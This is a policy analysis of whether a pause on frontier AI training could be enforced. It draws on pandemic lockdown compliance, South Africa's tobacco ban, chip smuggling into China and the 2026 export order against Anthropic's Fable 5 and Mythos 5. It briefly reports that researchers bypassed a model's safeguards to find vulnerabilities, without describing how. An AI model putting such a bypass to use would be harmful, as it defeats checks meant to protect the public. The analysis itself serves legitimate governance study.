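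A small staff can check many companies when those companies keep records and cooperate. According to an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee, the US export control agency made more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries in 2024 on how buyers were using exported goods, and it had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025. If a similar number of officers made the 2024 checks, each made about 130 that year, which would leave little time for each check. Monitoring a training run would take longer and require engineers whom AI companies pay far more than the government does.

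Penalties are the agency's other weakness. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, and calls this too little to deter. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay the maximum, $252 million. For a seller that keeps half the price as profit, such a fine would outweigh the gain only if the seller expected more than a 25% chance of being caught (0.25 × 2 = 0.5), although executives may also fear prison. The penalty depends on the price of the goods, but a forbidden AI model could be worth far more than the chips that trained it.

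### Penalties in existing AI laws

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

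The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion.

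None of these laws bans training above a set scale, so their penalties would not apply to a breach of a pause unless legislators changed them. The fines are also too small. A $1.5 billion fine would not deter a company from a forbidden run worth $10 billion, even if the company were certain to be caught, and a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision. The Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the European market may be a stronger threat, since losing those customers could cost more than the fine, but it would not deter a developer that wanted the model only for its own research.

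### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, taken offline for 18 days with a single letter. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after releasing the models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

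Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its older models available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it obeyed the order while disputing it. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

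The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this case the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

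The order's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in the letter. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered all foreign nationals. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The essay's main objection is that someone who sends a question to a model never receives its weights or code, so it is hard to say that the company has exported the model. The government could answer that rivals can use a model's replies to train a copy, but under the agency's own rules, potential access to a technology does not alone count as its release.

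Another company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked what evidence and procedure supported the order (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

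During the pandemic, governments also imposed restrictions before the law was settled. New Zealand's High Court ruled in August 2020 that the first nine days of the country's lockdown had been justified but unlawful, after most people had already obeyed. Anthropic likewise complied before any court had decided whether it had to. But Anthropic could expect a quick settlement, whereas a company facing a pause of several years would have much more reason to fight in court.

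The episode is good evidence that the American government can quickly stop a large, law-abiding company from selling a named model, even with a small enforcement staff. It is weaker evidence about a pause on training, because only a company's own staff, and perhaps the owner of its data centre, might know that it had continued a training run, whereas millions of customers would have noticed if Fable 5 had stayed online. Export law also gives the government no obvious power to stop American researchers from training a model in the United States, so a domestic pause would probably need a new law.

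## Economic cost, compensation and exemptions

Anthropic could afford to obey the export order of June 2026, which cost it 18 days of sales from two models. But in 2020, governments asked some people to give up wages they needed for that day's food. Those people kept going to work more than others did, and several governments tried paying them to stay at home.

### Who could afford to stay at home

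*Poverty and COVID-19 in Africa and Latin America* (Bargain and Aminjonov, 2021) used Google's phone-location records to compare trips to work in 242 regions of nine countries before and after lockdowns began, around 20 March 2020. Before the lockdowns, movement had followed much the same pattern in poor and better-off regions. Trips to work then fell by an average of 43% from their normal level, but the fall was about 4 percentage points smaller in regions that were poorer than their country's average. It was 7.8 percentage points smaller in the poorest quarter of regions than in the least poor quarter.

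Poverty made less difference to other trips. The gap was only 1.5 points for trips to grocers and pharmacies, with no reliable gap for other shops and leisure. This suggests that people in poor regions went out because they needed money, since people who doubted the danger would have gone to cafés too.

Some of this work was legal, because farms, food factories and delivery services largely stayed open. They employ many poor people, so the gap overstates disobedience. But only 36% of Peruvians and 39% of Nigerians owned a smartphone in 2018, so the records miss many of the poorest people and probably understate how much poverty affected movement.

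The United States had a similar divide. *Neighborhood income and physical distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic in the U.S* (Jay, Bor and colleagues, 2020) tracked about 19 million phones. Between the start of the year and April, the share of people who stayed home all day rose by 27.1 percentage points in the richest fifth of neighbourhoods and by 10.9 points in the poorest. People in poor neighbourhoods were more likely to go out to work, but no more likely to go elsewhere. State orders added only 2.4 points in the richest neighbourhoods and 1.5 in the poorest.

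The measure of work is crude, and Johns Hopkins NCRC's *Neighbourhood income and physical distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that it misses night shifts and may count students as workers. Still, this result doesn't require rich Americans to have been more law-abiding, since many of them could do their jobs from a laptop and staying at home cost them little.

### Paying people to comply

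*Self-isolation compliance in the COVID-19 era influenced by compensation* (Bodas and Peleg, 2020) found that 94% of respondents to an Israeli survey said they would quarantine if their lost wages were replaced, but less than 57% said they would without compensation. These are statements of intent, and respondents may also have seen the survey as a chance to ask for compensation.

British figures suggest that cost also reduces compliance by discouraging people from getting tested. The Resolution Foundation's *Tackling Covid-19* (2021) cites a survey from January 2021 in which 52% of people with symptoms said they had fully isolated, and only 22% had asked for a test. In a separate survey of people who had taken a test and were in contact with the tracing service, 86% reported complying. Some of the difference is probably due to people who could not afford to isolate and so avoided finding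 out whether they had to. An AI company that would have to stop work if it found a dangerous capability would have a similar reason not to look for one.

Evidence on actual movement shows a more modest effect. *Gimme Shelter. Social Distancing and Income Support in Times of Pandemic* (Aminjonov, Bargain and Bernard, 2021) extended the comparison of regions to 43 countries. Under stay-at-home orders, the gap in work trips between poorer and richer regions grew by 5.2 points. The gap was 3.3 points smaller when the government also supported the incomes of people who could not work. The effect was clearest in Africa. In Latin America the gap was only 1.3 points, and income support made no measurable difference.

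The strongest study design comes from Italy, where the government gave towns money for food vouchers in late March 2020. Part of the money depended on how far a town's average income in 2017 had fallen below a cut-off, so researchers could compare otherwise similar towns on either side of it. IZA's *Targeted COVID-19 relief programs improve compliance with confinement measures* (2021) reports that towns received an extra €0.58 per resident for each €1,000 their average income was below the cut-off. The transfers reduced movement by about 3% of its normal level in the week of the announcement, and the effect lasted for several weeks.

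That is a surprisingly large effect for 58 cents a head. The researchers suggest that people who received nothing may also have stayed at home more because the policy seemed fairer. This is possible, but an effect this large needs confirmation elsewhere.

### Strict rules and late money in Peru

Peru announced a national lockdown on 15 March 2020, within days of its first confirmed case. The government closed the borders and banned all business it considered non-essential, so that mainly health care, food, fuel and banking stayed open, according to *COVID-19 and heterogeneous vulnerabilities in the Peruvian labor market*. It began reopening the economy in May and ended the national lockdown on 30 June.

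About 68.5% of Peruvian workers had informal jobs, which the state does not regulate and which carry no unemployment benefits. In the lowest income group the figure was 89.9%, according to *A Tale of Two Pandemics* (Carreras, Vera and Visconti, 2021). Fewer than half of the households in that group had a refrigerator, so many had to keep returning to crowded markets for food. In the paper's phone survey of Peruvians at the end of May, poorer respondents were more willing to leave home for work, but no more willing to go out for leisure.

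Peru's government promised 380 soles, about $110, to 3 million poor households, and Vázquez-Rowe and Gandolfi (2020) report that it made further payments as the lockdown continued. But its records of who was poor were out of date. It missed so many people that it had to create two more programmes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘We’re invisible’*. Devpolicy Blog's *Why has Peru been so badly hit by COVID-19* (2020) adds that 58% of the population had no bank account, so many people had to collect their money in person, and the virus spread in the queues at banks.

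Peru paid some of its planned transfers late or not at all. By 25 September, almost three months after the lockdown ended, the government had spent 41% of what it had planned for transfers in 2020, according to *Peru's Social Policy Response to Covid-19* (Olivera, 2021). About 6.6 million fewer people were in work in the second quarter than a year earlier. *Role of Government Financial Support and Vulnerability Characteristics Associated with Food Insecurity* puts the fall in GDP for the year at 11.5%. Peru nevertheless had the highest excess mortality of 103 countries in 2020, according to *Analysis of Excess All-Cause Mortality and COVID-19 Mortality in Peru*.

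Disobedience does not account for all those deaths. The fall in employment suggests that millions of people stopped working, though some stopped because they had lost their customers. *COVID-19 pandemic response in South American countries* attributes the high mortality to a shortage of intensive-care beds and ventilators, of which Peru had fewer per person than any other country in the region. But Peru's aid probably did less for compliance than its size suggests, because the people who most needed it were the hardest to find and pay.

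### Essential businesses and American meatpacking

Every lockdown exempted some businesses, and an exemption was worth a lot of money. The US government published an advisory list of essential workers in March 2020 and added gun makers and sellers within days, after the industry lobbied. GameStop, a video game retailer, told its staff that it was essential because its products helped people work from home, though it soon closed its shops to customers.

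Meatpackers had a better claim, but their workers stood close together on fast production lines, and outbreaks had closed about twenty plants by late April. On 26 April Tyson Foods, one of the largest meat companies, warned in full-page newspaper advertisements that the food supply chain was breaking. Two days later President Trump signed an executive order directing the agriculture secretary to keep plants running under federal health guidance. The order put pressure on local health officials who wanted to close a plant, though it did not directly force any plant to open.

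A Democratic-led House subcommittee reported in 2022 that Tyson's lawyers had drafted a similar order, which the industry sent to the Department of Agriculture before Trump signed his. The subcommittee also concluded that the companies had exaggerated the risk of shortages. It had earlier counted at least 59,000 infections and 269 deaths among workers at five large meat companies in the pandemic's first year. Some of those workers would have caught the virus anyway, but a 2020 study by Taylor, Boulos and Almond linked livestock plants to 6% to 8% of American cases up to late July.

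### How Tesla reopened its Fremont factory

Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, employed about 10,000 people when Alameda County ordered residents to stay at home from 17 March 2020. The county sheriff's office said that day that the factory was not an essential business. Tesla kept making cars there until 23 March.

On 7 May, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced that manufacturers could reopen from the next day, but he let counties keep stricter rules, and Alameda County did. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told employees the factory would restart anyway. When county officials objected, Tesla sued the county on 9 May, and Musk threatened to move the company's headquarters out of California.

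On 11 May Musk announced on Twitter that Tesla was restarting production against the county's rules. He said he would be on the production line and asked that, if the police arrested anyone, they arrest only him. The county wrote to Tesla that the company could carry out only minimum basic operations until officials had approved a safety plan. Officials did not close the factory, arrest Musk or fine the company.

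Violating the COVID-19 restrictions could bring up to 90 days in jail or a fine of up to $1,000 a day. Tesla's Fremont factory built about 1,000 cars a day in 2019, so the maximum fine would have cost the company about a dollar a car.

Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin publicly supported reopening the factory, and on 12 May Trump tweeted that California should let Tesla open it "NOW". That evening the county said Tesla could expand its operations that week and reopen as soon as 18 May if it adopted extra safety measures, which the local police would check. Tesla dropped its lawsuit on 20 May. County records later showed roughly 440 infections among the factory's workers between May and December, but not how many of them caught the virus at work.

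Musk's defiance let Tesla reopen only about a week earlier, since the county was already discussing a reopening on 18 May. The state had also begun to relax its own rules, so the county's restriction was near its end. Most large manufacturers did not defy the rules in this way. General Motors, Ford and Fiat Chrysler kept their American car factories closed until 18 May, under an understanding with their union.

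Still, a county with a clear legal order did not enforce it against a famous company that had the president's support. Anthropic quickly obeyed an order it disputed, but that order came from the federal government. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that whether a large firm obeys depends partly on whether it has powerful allies. A pause that one American state imposed against the president's wishes would be especially weak. Musk now also runs SpaceXAI, so he would be subject to a pause too.

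### What an AI pause would cost, and who would pay

AI investment has become large enough to matter to the whole American economy. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. In January 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed about 39% of growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related investment. Neither figure measures how much growth a pause would remove, because the categories include ordinary computers and software, the country imports much of the equipment, and other industries might have grown faster if AI had not competed with them for money and electricity.

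Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft forecast capital spending of roughly $650 billion for the year, about 2% of American GDP, although they would spend some of it abroad. Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. A pause on training would not cancel these contracts, and Anthropic would have to find another use for the computing power or pay for it to stand idle.

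A pause could also hurt households through the stock market. In late 2025, Nvidia made up about 8% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and seven technology companies made up about a third. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dotcom collapse would cost American households more than $20 trillion. A pause might not cause such a crash, but its opponents would warn of one.

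The direct cost of a pause would fall on far fewer people than that of a lockdown. Peru had to find millions of poor households to compensate, whereas the American government could quickly list the main AI developers and the owners of their data centres. But a few companies with a lot to lose can organise much more easily than millions of workers. The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument that small groups organise more easily than large ones in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Silicon Valley investors and executives.

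Some companies could also bear a pause more easily than others, much as office workers could bear lockdowns more easily than street vendors in 2020. Google and Meta could rely on advertising revenue during a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling AI models, so they would have more reason to resist, especially if customers expected better models every few months.

### Would compensation make companies obey?

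Income support helps poor households comply with a lockdown by reducing their need to go out to work. A family with enough food gains less from a day's wages, so it has less reason to break the rules even when the police aren't watching. A profitable AI company has no such need, and it could gain just as much from a secret training run after being compensated as before.

Compensation would still deter cheating if the company lost it when caught. In the earlier example, the fine had to exceed $20 billion to deter a forbidden run. If the government also paid the company $4 billion of taxpayers' money and took it back on discovering a breach, a fine above $16 billion would be enough, because losing the payment would be part of the penalty.

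The case for helping a company is stronger if it might otherwise go bankrupt. A firm that can't pay for its data centres may see a forbidden training run as its only hope, and a fine does little to deter a company that is already failing. A government could take over some of the company's contracts or let the company delay payments. It would have to do this carefully, because companies that expect a rescue have a reason to sign larger contracts before a pause begins.

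Compensating AI companies for a pause might be expensive, but the amount would not be unprecedented. The US government lent small businesses about $800 billion during the pandemic through the Paycheck Protection Program and forgave most of the loans. Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Compensation for AI companies could likewise go mostly to shareholders, and voters may not want to compensate people who say their own product could destroy humanity.

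### Exemptions that a pause could survive

The easiest exemption to defend is permission to keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues would allow this, and it would greatly reduce the cost to customers and developers. But it would also make inspections harder. Developers improve many models by having them attempt a task repeatedly and rewarding the best attempts, so much of the computation in this kind of training consists of running the model. Existing models can also help design better ones. Lifland and colleagues propose reserving computing power for outside customers, which would limit both problems if auditors could confirm who the customers were.

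Safety research is harder to separate from forbidden work. A pause is supposed to give researchers time to make AI safe, and they may need to train models to test their ideas. But research done for safety can also make AI more useful. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers developed a method of training models on human preferences, partly as safety work, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. An exemption for small experiments with a fixed limit on computation would probably be safe enough. But if companies could exceed the limit by calling a project safety research, most of them would soon relabel other work to qualify.

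Exemptions by purpose have the same weakness. A general-purpose model trained for medicine may also be good at programming, and GameStop's claim suggests how far a business will stretch a definition. It would be safer to exempt systems that can do only the permitted task.

Military work would cause the most trouble for a pause because governments are reluctant to restrict it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In a small precedent from the pandemic, the Pentagon's head of procurement, Ellen Lord, said in April 2020 that factory closures in Mexico were hurting American military suppliers and that she would ask the Mexican government to help reopen the factories. The following month, Mexico classified transport equipment manufacturing as essential.

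A pause could probably survive if armed forces were allowed to keep using existing models. But an exemption that let them train stronger ones would undo an international pause, because neither the American nor the Chinese government could tell whether the other's secret project stayed within the exemption. It could also undo a domestic pause if companies moved their frontier training under military contracts.

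Governments would also have to decide who grants exemptions. In the meatpacking case, the Department of Agriculture was responsible for both protecting the food supply and supporting the industry, and it received a draft order from the companies. An agency that promotes the AI industry would be a similarly poor choice to decide which training runs are essential.

### Whether a pause would end the boom for good

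Some opponents fear that the investment boom would not return after a pause. Investors have paid for data centres partly because they expect much more capable models. If the law forbade those models, many projects would lose their purpose, chip makers would cancel expansions and researchers would find other jobs. Even after the pause ended, lenders might charge AI companies more because a government could stop training again.

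The recovery from the lockdowns gives some reason to doubt this. American GDP had returned to its pre-pandemic level by early 2021, and air passenger numbers passed their 2019 level in 2023. People still wanted to travel, and the aircraft and airports were still there. Demand for existing AI models could likewise keep many data centres busy during a pause. But Congress had given airlines about $54 billion to keep their workers, and everyone expected flights to resume. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, while an aircraft can fly for decades.

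The outcome would therefore depend mainly on how long the pause lasted. Most of the investment would probably return after a six-month pause, but after twenty years today's chips would be obsolete and many AI companies would have closed or moved into other work. The boom might also collapse without a pause if AI revenue fails to cover the spending. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up some beneficial AI, but they think the danger of superintelligence justifies this. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe far lower could reasonably disagree.

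*AI pause the case for ASAP* considers the objection that an early pause with major economic consequences could provoke a backlash and make later safety measures harder to pass. It replies that a first pause would make a second more likely, because people would know that a pause was possible. The Australian and New Zealand inquiries found that costly restrictions had left people less willing to accept them again, which suggests the opposite. But if companies keep signing contracts on the scale of Anthropic's, each year of delay will leave more investors, suppliers and workers with something to lose from a pause.

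## Black markets and smuggling under a ban

The South African government declared tobacco non-essential and banned its sale from 27 March to 17 August 2020. Officials argued that smokers were more likely to become seriously ill and that people who shared cigarettes would spread the virus. *The temporary ban on tobacco sales in South Africa* (Filby, van der Zee and van Walbeek, 2021) notes that India and Botswana also banned tobacco sales, but India's ban lasted only 6 weeks and Botswana's 12.

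The tobacco ban is the closest pandemic parallel to a ban on the chips and training runs behind frontier AI because it covered a product that others could supply at a profit. Most lockdown rules instead limited what people could do.

### How smokers responded

*When Cigarette Sales Suddenly Become Illegal* (van der Zee, Filby and van Walbeek, 2022) reports on three online surveys of smokers by REEP, a University of Cape Town research unit on tobacco and other excise taxes. 12,204 people answered in late April and early May, 23,631 in June, and 3,766 of the June group again after the ban. By June about 9% had quit. Of those still smoking, 93% had bought cigarettes during the ban.

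| | March, before the ban | May | June | September, after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price of 20 cigarettes | R33 | R57 | R114 | R35 |
| Multinational companies' share of cigarettes bought | 77% | 51% | Under 23% | 64% |

Prices more than tripled in three months, but people who kept smoking cut down by only 18% on average. Those who quit had been lighter smokers, so total consumption in the sample fell by little more than a fifth. That reduction is a modest success for a health measure, but an AI pause would fail if it prevented only a fifth of forbidden training.

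Van der Zee and colleagues suggest that smokers paid these prices partly because they knew the ban was temporary. A theory by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy predicts that addicts change their habits less when they expect a price rise to end. AI companies, by contrast, might comply more readily with a short pause, since six months is easier to wait out than a pause that may last for decades. Even so, a company that kept working through a six-month pause would gain a valuable lead over competitors that complied.

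### Where the cigarettes came from

Before the ban, 70% of respondents bought their cigarettes from supermarkets, petrol stations and other formal outlets, but almost none did during it. Filby and colleagues found that 27% relied mainly on friends and family during the ban, 25% on spaza shops (small informal convenience shops) and 11% on street vendors. Van Walbeek, Filby and van der Zee report in *Lighting up the illicit market* that people in the first survey also bought through WhatsApp groups and from acquaintances whose essential jobs let them travel.

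This trade grew quickly because much of it already existed. About a third of the cigarettes sold in South Africa before the ban were illicit, mostly because the manufacturer had not paid the tax. Smaller local and regional companies already sold through informal shops, and their share of respondents' cigarette purchases rose from 22% in March to almost 75% in June.

The government also left a large gap in its ban. After an industry group sued in May, officials reinterpreted the rules to let factories make cigarettes for export. *A Media Analysis of the COVID-19 Tobacco Sales Ban in South Africa* cites a press report that at least two-thirds of these cigarettes never left the country. That figure comes from a single article, but factories had an obvious reason to divert exports, since they could sell a pack at home for three times the usual price.

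Enforcement was weak long before the pandemic. The head of the tax authority abolished its specialist tobacco units in 2015, and his successor did not create a replacement until 2018. A finance minister later reported that the authority had seized about R600 million worth of tobacco in three years. The state lost more than R16 billion in tobacco taxes each year from 2020 to 2022, according to *Tax revenue lost due to illicit cigarettes in South Africa* (Vellios and van Walbeek, 2024). The seizures were therefore worth little more than 1% of the lost tax.

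Filby and colleagues conclude that a sales ban needs two conditions that South Africa did not meet. The government must have the illicit market under control beforehand, and it must ban manufacture, transport and distribution at the same time as sales.

### What the surveys could not measure

REEP advertised its surveys on Twitter and to people who had signed a petition against the ban, so respondents probably disliked the ban more than most smokers did. Women made up 61% of the June sample but only about 19% of South African smokers, and white people made up 57% of the sample but about 10% of smokers. Respondents also smoked about twice as much as the average smoker. Some may have hidden illegal purchases, and those angry about the ban had a reason to exaggerate how badly it was failing.

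A better sample supports the main result. *Quitting behavior during the tobacco sales ban in South Africa* (van Walbeek, Hill and Filby, 2023) used a broadly representative telephone survey from late 2020, in which 7.8% of smokers said they had quit during the ban. More than half of them had started again by the interview. The close match with REEP's 9% may be partly luck, because the first REEP survey, which the team weighted to resemble the smoking population, gave 16%. But in all three surveys, most smokers carried on smoking.

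An earlier survey by South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council seemed to show much better compliance. In mid-April, only 12% of smokers said they had bought cigarettes since the ban. According to REEP, this was because about 90% of smokers had stocked up beforehand and had not yet run out. Regulators could likewise mistake stockpiling for compliance during an AI pause, because a company that bought plenty of chips beforehand would not need smuggled ones in the first months.

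None of these surveys measured whether the ban reduced COVID-19 infections or hospital admissions, which was its purpose.

### Whether the black market outlived the ban

Vellios and van Walbeek estimate the illicit trade by taking the number of cigarettes people say they smoke, adding 5% because smokers tend to under-report, and subtracting the number on which manufacturers paid tax. By this measure, illicit cigarettes made up 40% of the market in 2019, 58% in 2020, 60% in 2021 and 58% in 2022. The 2020 figure is weak evidence that the illicit market persisted after the ban, because every sale was illegal for almost five months of that year. The 2021 and 2022 figures are better evidence. BusinessLive's *Failure to end the illicit cigarette trade has cost SA billions* (2024) puts the share at well over 60% in 2023, and Nkwanyane (2026), in *South Africa's illicit cigarette trade is booming*,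 reports no significant fall since.

It is harder to say how much of the rise the ban caused, because the illicit share had grown from about 5% in 2009 without a ban. In *Comments on the tobacco excise tax increases* (2021), REEP told parliament that the share fell to between 25% and 30% in 2019, but Vellios and van Walbeek's later figures show it rising that year. The ban reversed a decline if the earlier account is right, or sped up an existing rise if the later one is.

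The ban probably did have some lasting effect. Many smokers tried cheap local brands for the first time and kept buying them. In a 2025 article quoted by IT-Online, van Walbeek and Filby argue that the ban created "distribution networks that had not previously existed".

REEP estimated that the ban itself cost the government about R6 billion in cigarette tax. Estimates of the later losses are larger but differ. The tax authority puts lost excise at R40 billion between 2020 and 2025, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Illicit Tobacco Cost S. Africa $2.4B Over Last Five Years*. Vellios and van Walbeek's figures, which include value-added tax, exceed R40 billion within three years.

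A short AI pause could also leave smuggling networks behind, but they would have less business afterwards. Illicit cigarettes stayed popular because they were cheaper than taxed ones, whereas most companies could buy chips legally once a pause ended and would have little reason to pay a smuggler.

### Smuggled chips in China

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, and these controls are the closest thing to a test of a ban on AI hardware. In the first year, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly weaker chips that the rules allowed. The Commerce Department banned those in October 2023. Industry sources cited in Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee said that large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's H100 chips was under way by early 2024. Allen found no public evidence of it before October 2023. In mid-2024 journalists interviewed people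 in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

South African smokers turned to black-market sellers who already had years of experience. But chip-smuggling networks seem to have grown large within months, so not having a black market before a ban offers little protection against smuggling when the goods are valuable enough.

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary widely. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the 2024 figure at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Its probabilistic model drew partly on online listings of chips for sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the whole period to the end of 2025 and gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. By comparison,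 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers legally bought a little over 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign suppliers.

The lower end of Epoch AI's range is the best supported, because indictments and investigative reports describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Some of those allegations may prove false, but much smuggling also goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries often record the same shipment differently.

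The median estimate is large enough to matter for a pause. If gathered in one place, all 660,000 chips could carry out about 55 simultaneous hundred-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, though in practice they are spread among many buyers.

### Prosecutions and changing rules

Several criminal cases since May 2025 suggest that AI chips have been diverted, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that month that there was no evidence of it. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The following month the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of chips.

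The largest known case came in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders. The prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of a scheme to divert them to China. They did not charge Supermicro itself.

American law allows up to 20 years in prison for deliberate export violations, but the chance of being caught is a weaker deterrent. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power has never appeared in an indictment or a news report. The export control agency has few inspectors, and Allen describes smugglers deceiving inspectors who announced their visits.

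US rules on chip exports kept changing. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including those that smugglers used as transit points. In April the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for that market. In May it dropped the Biden rule before companies had to comply, and that summer it agreed to allow H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for the much stronger H200 case by case, under a plan that would give the government 25% of the proceeds.

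Smuggling of Nvidia chips into China continued after Washington tightened export controls in 2025. Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that at least $1 billion worth of chips arrived illegally in the next three months.

Selling chips for a share of the revenue resembles taxing cigarettes instead of banning them. Van der Zee and colleagues think a large tax increase would have done about as much for public health as South Africa's ban, while raising revenue and probably without strengthening the illicit market. Legal chip sales may likewise take customers from smugglers, but they can't replace a pause, because a company that has paid the levy can still use the chips to train a forbidden model.

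### Which features carry over to AI

AI chips share the features that made cigarettes easy to smuggle. They are small, buyers will pay far more than the official price, and one chip looks much like another. A smuggler also gains more from each item, since an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, as much as 4,800 packs of cigarettes at their peak price in June 2020.

Many companies can make cigarettes, and smokers can grow their own tobacco, but TSMC manufactures nearly all the processors for leading American AI chips. This makes it much easier to meet Filby and colleagues' condition that a government control both manufacture and sales. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose controlling both through limits on chip production, a global register and a record of each chip's owners from the factory onwards. They accept that some of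 their other mechanisms, particularly changes to the hardware, are not yet ready to use.

Such controls would work best if governments began them before a pause. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that growth continued, a register of new chips only would, after one year, cover about 60% of all AI computing power ever sold, and 84% after two. Chips smuggled before the register began would make up a smaller share of the total each year.

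Using chips is also harder to hide than smoking a cigarette, which takes only a match and leaves no evidence after a few minutes. The 12,000 H100s needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days would draw roughly 17 megawatts, including servers and cooling, as much as a small town. They would also need fast connections, technicians and a building.

This advantage is smaller at the low limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. At the rate they assume, 1,000 H100s would reach that limit in about 12 days and draw less than 1.5 megawatts, which is less than many ordinary industrial sites use. The draft's 16-chip limit would make an unmonitored cluster of this size illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it.

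The export controls also lack enforcement inside China, which a joint pause might provide. Chinese law doesn't forbid companies to own American chips, so a buyer who gets them into the country can install them in an ordinary data centre without fear of the police. If China joined a pause, its officials would have a reason to search for unregistered chips, and they could offer an amnesty to owners who declared them. The controls' poor record is therefore strong evidence about a pause that the United States tries to impose on an unwilling China, but much weaker evidence about one that both governments want to enforce. However, if the Chinese government secretly wanted to keep training, it could use the smuggled chips itself, and the United States would have no sales records for them.

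### Leaks that chip controls do not reach

A company can train a model on rented chips without owning or importing any. Through 2025 American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and several did so in Southeast Asia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the Commerce Department restrict this. Renting is a serious gap in export controls, but a pause could stop it more easily than it could stop smuggling. Data centre owners can cut off their customers, so governments can hold the owners responsible for what those customers train. This works only if every country with large data centres takes part.

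Open-weight models are harder to control because their developers have published the weights, and anyone with a copy can run or modify them without permission. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months. Leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so open models are further behind the true frontier.

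The small gap suggests that a unilateral American pause would be short-lived. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that it might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought that even a joint American and Chinese pause would last only a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up, unless other countries joined the pause or the two powers stopped them.

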